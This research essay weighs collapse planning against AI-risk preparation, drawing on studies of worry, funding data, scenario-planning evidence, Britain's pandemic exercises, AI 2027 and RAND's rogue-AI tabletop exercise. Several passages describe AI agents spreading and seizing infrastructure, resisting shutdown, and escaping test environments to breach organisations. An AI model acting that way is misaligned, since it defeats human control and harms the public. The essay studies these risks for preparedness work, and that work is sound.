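*Big bang, low bar* answers the *Nature* editorial with a principle from risk management: the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. This is a good reason to keep discussing extinction. But a collapse that killed a billion people would also be very bad, so collapse planners can use the same principle. The principle also doesn't determine how to divide working time between two dangers that both deserve attention.

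### Experiments on competing worries

The dispute over extinction talk has been tested experimentally. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Most participants were American, and 1,500 were British. Some read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets would differ in content but not tone.

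Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter if it happened. The table shows how the average ratings of people who read the extinction headlines differed from those of the control group.

| Rating | February or May | June |
|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12* |
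| Immediate harms are likely (1 to 10) | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Immediate harms would matter (1 to 10) | −0.42* | +0.11* |

\* Not statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

The extinction headlines made people take extinction more seriously, and concern about present harms mostly held steady or rose a little. The exception was a fall of 0.42 points in May that narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hoes and Gilardi asked 4,800 new people the same question in June, the fall didn't reappear. Their figures imply a margin of error of about ±0.3 points, so a true drop of more than about 0.2 points in that group is unlikely.

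I think that is good evidence against a large effect on worry, at least from one sitting, but reading five headlines is different from reading them for three years. Rating scales also let participants avoid the choice at issue, because they can give every danger a nine.

The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* draws a stronger conclusion, that one worry about AI usually increases another. The experiments support this only weakly. The clearest evidence was the 0.18-point rise in February, and the June figure was smaller and could have been due to chance.

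Psychologists call the general idea the "finite pool of worry", and COVID-19 gave them a chance to test it. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues) reports surveys of the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. There was little sign that their concern about climate change had fallen, and they still ranked it as a bigger threat than the virus. In Norway, a panel of nearly 8,000 people did become slightly less worried about the climate between January 2020 and January 2021. But the change was unrelated to how much they worried about catching the virus, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that one worry displaces another.

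In *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2020) studied cities in the United States, Italy and China. They found that as people turned their attention to the pandemic, they paid less attention to climate change and terrorism but did not worry less about them. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* likewise describes survey evidence as favouring a finite pool of attention over a finite pool of worry.

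This offers collapse planners only limited reassurance, because preparing for AI takes meetings, drafting and parliamentary time, all of which depend on attention. An official who still worries about AI but hasn't worked on it in six months isn't preparing for it. But a pandemic that closed schools and filled hospitals drew about as much attention away from other issues as anything could, and a report on how to survive a blackout would presumably draw away far less.

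None of these studies tests whether hearing about collapse weakens preparation for AI. A direct test would give some people a collapse scenario, some an AI scenario and some neither, then ask everyone to divide a fixed budget between AI safety, resilience and other things. Unlike ratings, a fixed budget would force people to choose between these uses. Asking again a month later would show whether any effect lasted. The test would be more useful with civil servants than with the public.

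### Whether gloomy messages lead to action

Collapse planning could also harm AI preparation by making people feel that nothing is worth doing. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu et al., 2024) reports the largest relevant experiment, which tested 11 kinds of message on 59,440 people in 63 countries. It measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share information, and effort on a tedious task that got real trees planted.

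The gloomy message increased information sharing the most, by about 12 percent. But it reduced the effort people put into planting trees and lowered support for climate policy among sceptics. So a frightening collapse scenario might be shared widely and still make its readers less willing to do laborious work. It's unclear how far this applies to AI. Alignment researchers and emergency planners do laborious work because it's their job, and a few minutes of gloomy messaging would probably affect them less than it would affect a volunteer in an online survey.

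Extinction messages may have a similar weakness. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns built on existential risk have not produced lasting public mobilisation. They blame people's reluctance to think about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth, and the story's lack of connection to their own lives. They say concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health, and they tested messages on 1,063 people to check this. If they're right, a story about empty pharmacies might move people more than one about extinction, and a modest collapse story could introduce people to the subject of AI, though none of these studies tested that.

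A survey of apocalyptic beliefs comes closest to linking collapse and AI. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) describes how the psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues questioned 1,409 American adults about the end of the world. Nearly a third expected it within their lifetime. Each person then read about one of five kinds of global risk, such as economic breakdown, nuclear war or technological dangers like unregulated AI. They said how severe the risk was and whether they would support extreme measures against it, such as martial law or spending a massive part of the national budget.

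People who thought the world would end soon generally did not give up. According to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, those who also thought humans were causing it saw more risk and supported stronger action. People who expected a divine power to end the world were less willing to support prevention.

Most collapse planners are among those who blame humans, so this finding is weak evidence against the idea that thinking about collapse makes people fatalistic. But it comes from a survey, and anxiety may lead people both to expect the apocalypse and to want drastic action. Each participant also considered only one kind of risk, so we can't tell from the results whether people who fear famine would accept less AI safety to prevent it. And support for martial law is a poor measure of how well people would prepare for AI.

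### A funder that moved from resilience to AI

In one well-documented case of competition for staff and money, the money went towards AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, had supplied most of ALLFED's income for years. Denkenberger (2025), in *ALLFED emergency appeal*, writes that the charity learned at the end of 2024 that it would get far less than expected because the fund's priorities had shifted towards AI safety. He asked the public for $800,000 to prevent cuts, but ALLFED made them later in 2025.

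The fund's figures fit his account. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $30,000 for ALLFED out of $34.33 million. ALLFED had already received a $40,000 advance, so the final decision apparently brought it no more money. The six evaluators on the main panel recommended giving it nothing, and the whole $30,000 came from a smaller panel concerned with freedom.

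*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorts all 89 recipients by what they work on. About $29.4 million went to AI, $2.6 million to biological risks, and roughly $161,000, or half a percent of the total, to other global catastrophes. The post's author had the impression that earlier rounds were more varied, with more money for nuclear risk and all-hazards resilience, but didn't analyse those years in the same depth. The author had also seen many past recipients switch to AI work, so some of the shift happened inside organisations that kept their grants.

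The fund seems to have had enough money for both AI and resilience. It had expected to give away $10 million to $20 million that year and ended up recommending far more, so it could have restored ALLFED's budget and still exceeded its estimate with its other grants. The evaluators seem to have judged that resilience was worth less than the next AI project. This deliberate change in priorities was a distraction only if they were wrong, which depends on the earlier question of where a dollar does more good.

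The reverse risk, that planning for collapse takes resources from AI safety, looks small by comparison. Denkenberger estimates ALLFED's annual needs at less than 1 percent of what the effective altruism community spends on AI safety, and he agrees that AI safety should get more money in total. Even if all the money he asked for had come from AI safety work, that work would have shrunk very little.

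The two kinds of work also sometimes overlap. Denkenberger's appeal presents resilience partly as protection against disasters that AI might cause, such as engineered pandemics and cyberattacks on the power grid. The overlap is real, though a charity in his position has an obvious reason to point it out when donors care about AI. Other funding has also become available. ALLFED (2025) reports a new American policy project funded by Longview, and Granted AI, a grants directory, lists a separate climate change round of $2 million to $4 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's plans for 2026.

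One fund is a narrow basis for judging governments. Even where resilience and AI have separate budgets, they compete for the time of ministers and senior officials, which seldom appears in accounts. To show that resilience work displaces AI work, a researcher would have to compare diaries and agendas, for instance how often a national security council discussed AI before and after it began a large resilience programme.

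### Whether a backup plan makes people careless

Moral hazard has the thinnest evidence. In the resilient foods study, Denkenberger and colleagues asked whether knowing that people could survive a nuclear winter would make nuclear war more likely or more destructive. They doubted that leaders on the brink of war would think much about hunger in countries nobody was attacking. But a backup plan might lead governments to keep larger arsenals in peacetime. To estimate the effect, they looked at what happened in the 1980s, when scientists first warned of nuclear winter and the fear went up instead of down:

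1. The warnings raised the expected deaths from a nuclear war from hundreds of millions to billions, about a tenfold increase. They count this as 1,000 percent.
2. Nuclear arsenals shrank by about 20 percent while the Cold War was still going on. Mikhail Gorbachev gave the nuclear winter studies as one reason. Later cuts don't count, because by then relations had improved.
3. The warheads that went were probably aimed at places with fewer people and less to burn, so the damage a war could do fell by only about 10 percent.
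4. Dividing 10 percent by 1,000 percent gives 0.01. Each 1 percent change in the expected harm therefore changed the potential damage by about 0.01 percent.

They conclude that moral hazard would cut the benefit of resilient foods by about 1 percent. If the foods would otherwise have saved a billion people, they would save 990 million. The survey version of the model uses a higher average, 4 percent, to allow for error. Sandberg's version uses 0.4 percent, because the Soviet Union was also running out of money and might have cut its arsenal anyway.

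The fourth step is unreliable because it treats percentage rises and falls as equivalent. It counts a tenfold rise as a 1,000 percent increase, but reversing that rise is only a 90 percent fall. By this arithmetic, a plan that removed the fear of nuclear winter altogether would raise the potential damage by only 0.9 percent, although it might be expected to restore the full 10 percent that the fear had removed. Using ratios avoids this problem. If a tenfold rise in expected harm cut the damage by a tenth, then preparations that prevented 30 percent of the harm would make a war about 1.6 percent more destructive. That would cancel about 4 percent of their benefit, the same figure as in the survey version. The effect is therefore still small, provided that one episode in the 1980s is a fair guide.

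I don't think it is for AI developers. A nuclear arsenal is large and slow to change, and the government that controls it would lose much of its own population in a war. An AI company can drop a safety test in an afternoon, and it gains from being first while the public bears most of the damage if something goes wrong.

A backup makes people careless only if fear of the consequences was holding them back. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept developing AI after warning that it could cause extinction, so a food reserve seems unlikely to make them speed up. Governments seem more likely to become less careful. A minister who knows that hospitals can run on paper records for three weeks might approve AI control of the power grid a year sooner, and a regulator might accept a weaker safety case from the company that supplies the AI.

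Trusting a safeguard close to the developer is probably a bigger problem than trusting stored food. A safeguard that people rely on is worse than none if it doesn't work. The companies whose models broke into real organisations in 2026 trusted that their test environments were isolated, and would hardly have chosen to run the same tests on the open internet.

The 1 percent figure also depends on the backup helping in the same disaster that carelessness makes more likely. With AI, careless development could raise the chance of a disaster in which stored food is no help. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of an AI disaster that kills 100 million people, and a separate 1 percent chance of one that kills all eight billion. Backups that prevented 30 percent of the deaths in the smaller disaster would save three million lives on average. But suppose the backups also made people slightly more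 careless, raising the chance of the smaller disaster from 10 to 10.1 percent and of the larger one from 1 to 1.01 percent. On average, the smaller disaster would then kill about 70,000 more people and the larger one 800,000 more, which would cancel 29 percent of the benefit. If carelessness made both disasters 3.5 percent more likely, instead of 1 percent, the backups would do more harm than good.

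These numbers are invented, and a lower chance of extinction would make the backups look much better. But the example shows that a very small change in behaviour can matter when the backups can't mitigate the worst outcome. A government could guard against this by deciding whether to approve each AI system as if the backups didn't exist.

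## Whether planning from scenarios leads to better preparation

Collapse planners work mostly from scenarios, and so do many people who prepare for AI. The method became famous after Shell, which had adopted it in the late 1960s, coped well with the 1973 oil price shock. By 1981, 38 percent of the thousand largest American companies said they used it. Evidence that it works is scarce. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes a company whose managers decided to invest in shops because of one scenario, but calls evidence of any effect on executives' judgement "almost nonexistent". In a review, the European Environment Agency found 52 studies that evaluated scenario planning but still called for a broader evidence base.

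### What scenarios do to experts' judgement

One of the few tests of scenario planning on working professionals took place at American transport agencies. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) describes three one-day workshops in which experts judged real proposals for roads, railways and ports over the next 30 years. The experts gave their opinions a few days beforehand. They spent the morning on one scenario and the afternoon comparing results from three or four, then gave their opinions again.

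At a state transport department, 55 percent of the judgements changed. At a port, 69 percent changed, but the experts' average confidence stayed at about 81 percent. In the third workshop, 27 experts chose between committing money to specific projects and investing more flexibly. The share of recommendations for specific projects fell from 65 to 50 percent.

There was no control group, and people who answer the same question twice in a week often give different answers, so we can't attribute every change to the scenarios. The shift towards flexibility is less likely to be random, because the changes went mostly in that direction. It is also the change that someone preparing for an uncertain technology would want.

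By lunchtime, experts at the port who had worked from only one scenario had tended to become more favourable to proposals that suited it and less favourable to those that didn't. This result is partly circular, since the same experts had voted on which proposals suited the scenario, but it is a reason not to plan from only one. The experts who had been most certain beforehand changed only about 36 percent of their judgements, so people with the firmest views on AI may also learn the least from a scenario exercise.

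None of this shows that the new judgements were better. *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Perceptions of Organizational Agility* looked for a wider benefit from about four months of scenario work in four companies, and found no significant change in participants' perceptions of their organisations' agility.

Forecasting tournaments can measure accuracy directly. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned forecasters to 45 minutes of training in either scenarios or probability, or to no training. They scored each forecast by its squared errors, from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. Among people working alone, scores for forecasts from the first week of a question averaged 0.44 without training, 0.41 after scenario training and 0.40 after probability training. Over the whole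 year, scenario training improved accuracy, but probability training improved it more.

The scenario lessons also included warnings against predicting too much change and against assigning probabilities that add up to more than 100 percent. Those warnings may have helped as much as the scenarios did.

### Why imagined futures seem likelier

Planning from scenarios has a real weakness, because imagining an event can make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978), students who imagined Jimmy Carter winning the coming presidential election came to think it more likely. *Repeated simulation increases belief in the future occurrence of uncertain events* (Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau, 2023) found that repeatedly imagining events in their own lives made people believe in them more only if they had been unsure to begin with,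 and not if they already expected the events or found them implausible. If the same holds for public events, a collapse scenario will most influence people who have no settled view of collapse.

Working through scenarios can distort experts' judgment too. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' political forecasts for almost 20 years and found that "foxes", who draw on many ideas, were more accurate than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything. He then asked some of the experts to work through scenarios for the break-up of Canada. According to Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, the probabilities they gave to the possible outcomes added up to 100 percent before the exercise and to 158 percent on average afterwards, with the foxes' reaching 209 percent.

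Suppose an expert gives Canada a 30 percent chance of breaking up, then considers three separate routes to a break-up. Each seems plausible, so the expert gives each 20 percent, and the total doubles to 60 percent without any new evidence. Even after the probabilities were scaled back to total 100 percent, the foxes' forecasts were only about as accurate as the hedgehogs'. The economist Bryan Caplan adds in *Mind Wide Open* that foxes who specialised in the subject were the worst affected.

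These results count against using scenarios to estimate how likely a collapse is. They matter less to a hospital manager who uses a blackout scenario to find out how long the diesel will last. But the two uses are hard to separate, because a minister who has just spent a day on a vivid collapse scenario may then divide a budget between collapse and AI, which requires some idea of how likely each is. A sensible precaution would be to write down the estimates before the exercise and have someone who wasn't there check any change.

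### How Britain prepared for influenza

Britain's preparations for a pandemic are a much larger test. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, *Module 1 report*, Hallett (2024) concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Its only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza.

The British government's 2019 risk assessment included two scenarios relevant to Covid-19. In one, influenza made half the population ill and killed 820,000 people. In the other, a new infectious disease made 2,000 people ill and killed 200. These numbers were low because officials had modelled the disease on the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003, which basic contact tracing could contain. Nobody had planned for a new disease that spread like influenza. By June 2023, Covid-19 had killed more than 225,000 people in Britain.

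Planners were reasonable to prioritize influenza, since experts considered it the biggest pandemic risk and still do. Their mistake was to use one scenario to prepare for every pandemic. Mass illness was also a given in the influenza scenario, so planners concentrated on coping with the sick and the dead and thought little about stopping the spread.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat, told the inquiry that the secretariat didn't have the capacity to work through several pandemic scenarios. Each scenario does take time, but a few that called for different responses would have been enough to expose the gap. For example, a disease that people can pass on before they feel ill requires testing on a larger scale than either of the 2019 scenarios did.

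### What the exercises found, and what happened next

In Exercise Alice, held in February 2016, officials planned for a disease similar to COVID-19. In the scenario, an outbreak in England of MERS, a deadly coronavirus, grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. Officials discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people during its 2015 outbreak. They listed 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing, a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation, and a briefing on South Korea.

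The Department of Health never assigned the actions to anyone. It partly completed some of them, but not the briefing or the planning for quarantine. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, didn't learn of the exercise until 2022.

Exercise Cygnus was much bigger. Over three days in October 2016, more than 950 people dealt with an imaginary influenza pandemic in its seventh week. The exercise showed that Britain's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic, and produced 22 detailed lessons on problems such as the shortage of extra capacity in hospitals and social care.

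A committee of ministers met in February 2017 and agreed to look at keeping non-essential workers at home, at more varied pandemic scenarios, and at more radical ways to control transmission. The new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board left all three out of its work plan. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, and the committee of ministers never met again. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him. An exercise can make people careless if they mistake setting up a committee afterwards for preparing.

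Choosing the wrong scenario and failing to act on an exercise are separate failures, and correcting one would not have corrected the other. If Britain had carried out every lesson of Cygnus, it would have had more hospital and care capacity, but probably no system for mass contact tracing, because the exercise started in week seven, after the weeks when tracing is most useful. If it had run a perfect coronavirus exercise but shelved the results, as it did with Alice's, the better report would not have improved its preparation.

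South Korea expanded its laboratories and isolation rooms after MERS, and it quickly found and isolated people with Covid-19 in January 2020. It was reacting to a real outbreak, while British officials had only discussed one. Comparing two countries provides weak evidence, but it suggests that an emergency prompts a government to prepare much more than an exercise does. Hallett says better preparation might have avoided some of the deaths and costs, but that nobody could reasonably have expected Britain to be fully ready.

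Her ten recommendations address both failures. To improve the choice of scenarios, she wants governments to assess a representative range instead of one reasonable worst case, and outside "red teams" to challenge officials' assumptions. To make exercises more useful, she wants a nationwide pandemic exercise at least every three years, with a report published within three months of each exercise and an action plan within six. She also recommends an independent body to advise on preparedness.

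### AI 2027 as a scenario and as a forecast

AI 2027, the best-known AI scenario, uses a detailed story to make predictions, despite Tetlock's evidence against this approach. Published in April 2025, it describes AI development from 2025 to the end of 2027. It offers its authors' best guess, based on trends, expert comments and war games, and contains many predictions that events could prove wrong.

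The AI 2027 team had some reason for confidence. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had written a similar story in 2021 about the years up to 2026. *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the following four years.

A detailed story is still very unlikely to come true as a whole. If it has ten steps, each with an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the chance of all ten happening is about 11 percent. It makes more sense to grade the predictions separately. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) did this in February in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that pace from the scenario's publication onward, the events it places at the end of 2027 would happen in about the middle of 2029.

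The grade may be too harsh. The speed-up that AI gives to AI research is one of the hardest things to measure. The AI Futures Project said it had overestimated it at the start of 2025, before a METR study suggested a lower figure. The speed-up grew considerably during the year, but from a lower starting point than the one in the scenario.

By November 2026 the authors had sharply shortened their forecasts again. They now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow it down. The scenario looked too fast in February, but its most important date now looks roughly right. Its political predictions, such as how governments would behave in a race and what a misaligned AI would do after winning one, remain untested, and a good record on the speed of AI is weak evidence that they are right.

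Evidence that AI 2027 changed a particular decision is hard to find. The clearest case involves Kokotajlo's earlier story, which he published about a year before OpenAI hired him. AI 2027 has influenced the debate, but Hallett held Cygnus to a higher standard than that.

### A tabletop exercise on rogue AI

RAND has taken a different approach that doesn't require players to believe the story. In its exercise *Robot Insurgency*, they act as the senior officials who advise the American president. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, each about two hours long. Current and former officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts filled the rest.

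The exercise begins after a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and power and water systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are now spreading around the world and taking over factories. RAND wanted to find out what the players would need to know, what capabilities they would wish they had, and which plans someone should write in advance.

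The players struggled most to work out who was behind the attack. If China had launched it, they wanted to prepare for war over Taiwan. If a rogue AI had, they wanted China's immediate help in locking down networks. They could hardly do both. They also wanted to shut down infected machines without shutting down everything, but didn't know which machines to choose or whether the government could do it.

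Jedlička complained that stories of gradual decline treat people as onlookers. Two of the four groups did discuss the public, but they disagreed about whether civilians should destroy dangerous robots themselves.

These findings are useful because people can start work on a list of infrastructure or a hotline to Beijing before a crisis. But Smith and colleagues report what players said they needed, not what any agency did afterward. RAND plans to run the exercise again and give players some of the missing capabilities, such as rapid attribution. Comparing those runs with the first four would at least show whether the capabilities change the players' decisions.

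Such exercises are now common. RAND's Rich Girven counts 52 runs of nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of play. In Canada, the office that supports the prime minister and cabinet co-hosted a full-day exercise in spring 2025. It led to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, which urges governments to act immediately. Judging by Cygnus, the number of exercises is a poor measure of preparation. A better measure would be the number of resulting actions with a named owner, a budget and a deadline.

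*Robot Insurgency* also shares a weakness with Cygnus: it starts late, when 26 people are dead and nobody doubts that there is an emergency. In the real incidents of 2026, the hard decision came much earlier, when OpenAI's staff looked at an alert and decided to let a test continue. *Today's AI Threat*, from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that disruption from AI will look less like a sudden nuclear attack than like the uncertain, spreading effects of a nuclear winter. A government that rehearses only the sudden attack may repeat Britain's mistake with influenza.

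### Preparations that AI shares with other disasters

All-hazards planners don't have to choose a single scenario, but they need several different ones to discover which capabilities they lack. Hammond described Britain's system as broadly all-hazards, a set of capabilities that officials could rapidly adapt. It failed because officials had no mass testing to adapt, and no scenario had prompted them to build it. A plan for one cause is more detailed, but much of the work is wasted if planners chose the wrong cause.

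The players in *Robot Insurgency* asked for both kinds of preparation. The table sorts their requests and some other common proposals by whether they would also be needed in a war, a pandemic or a long blackout.

| Preparation | Needed in other disasters? | What AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Backup communications | Yes | They must not depend on networks the AI may control |
| Continuity of government | Yes | Officials need to check that an order comes from a real person |
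| Backups for food, finance and health care | Yes | They must last through a shutdown the government chose |
| Messages to the public | Yes | People need to know which machines to avoid or switch off |
| Contact with rival governments | Partly | Rivals may have to disconnect networks together |
| Shutting down selected machines | Partly, in cyberattacks | The AI may resist or move elsewhere |
| Rapid analysis of AI models | No | It helps to show who or what is responsible |
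| Testing models before release | No | It can reveal dangerous abilities early |
| Controls on computing | No | They limit who can build or run the most powerful systems |
| Alignment research | No | It deals with the source of the danger |

The shared preparations include many of the measures now called "no regrets" because they are useful even if an AI emergency never comes. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes a January meeting on such measures, where two members of Congress and outside experts broadly agreed that the risks will grow with AI's abilities and don't depend on a single technological milestone. But only the measures in the last four rows, and to some extent the shutdown of selected machines, make an AI emergency less likely or easier to stop. Taking every measure in the first four rows would make a government much better at surviving a loss of control without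 helping it prevent one.

An engineered pandemic requires both kinds of preparation. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten RAND exercises in which 119 people faced a pandemic from an AI-generated virus that escaped by accident. Hospitals need the same beds and protective equipment whoever designed the virus, but officials also have to find out which AI model produced the virus and whether someone else could use that model to make another.

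### What each kind of exercise would miss

A government that rehearsed a three-week national blackout would learn where fuel runs out, which pharmacies close and how to get messages to remote towns. The players would all agree to restore power as soon as possible, which could be a serious mistake in an AI emergency because copies of the system might restart too. Since a blackout exercise has no opponent, the players wouldn't practise deciding when it is safe to reconnect. The exercise also leaves out the months before the emergency, when a regulator might have delayed a dangerous model, and any slow loss of human influence that happens without a blackout.

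An AI-only exercise has the opposite gaps. The players in *Robot Insurgency* asked for backups for food, finance and health care, but no one can find out in two hours whether a hospital can work on paper for two weeks. They admitted they didn't know what their emergency measures would do to the economy and society. The people who would know, such as hospital managers, grid engineers and council officials, didn't take part. Cygnus had a similar gap, because only 8 of the 42 local resilience forums in England and Wales took part. An exercise about AI alone would also overlook a war or a pandemic that strikes while governments are struggling with AI.

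A joint exercise could cover most of these gaps without costing much more than two separate ones. It might open with an ambiguous alert from an AI company and no deaths. Players would have to decide whether to interrupt a valuable system that may be harmless. If they wait, the system spreads, and they have to choose what to shut down. Local teams then try to keep real hospitals and water plants running with the supplies they actually have, while AI specialists look for surviving copies of the system and advise on when to reconnect. Running the opening several times, with some false alarms, would also discourage players from assuming that every alert signals a catastrophe.
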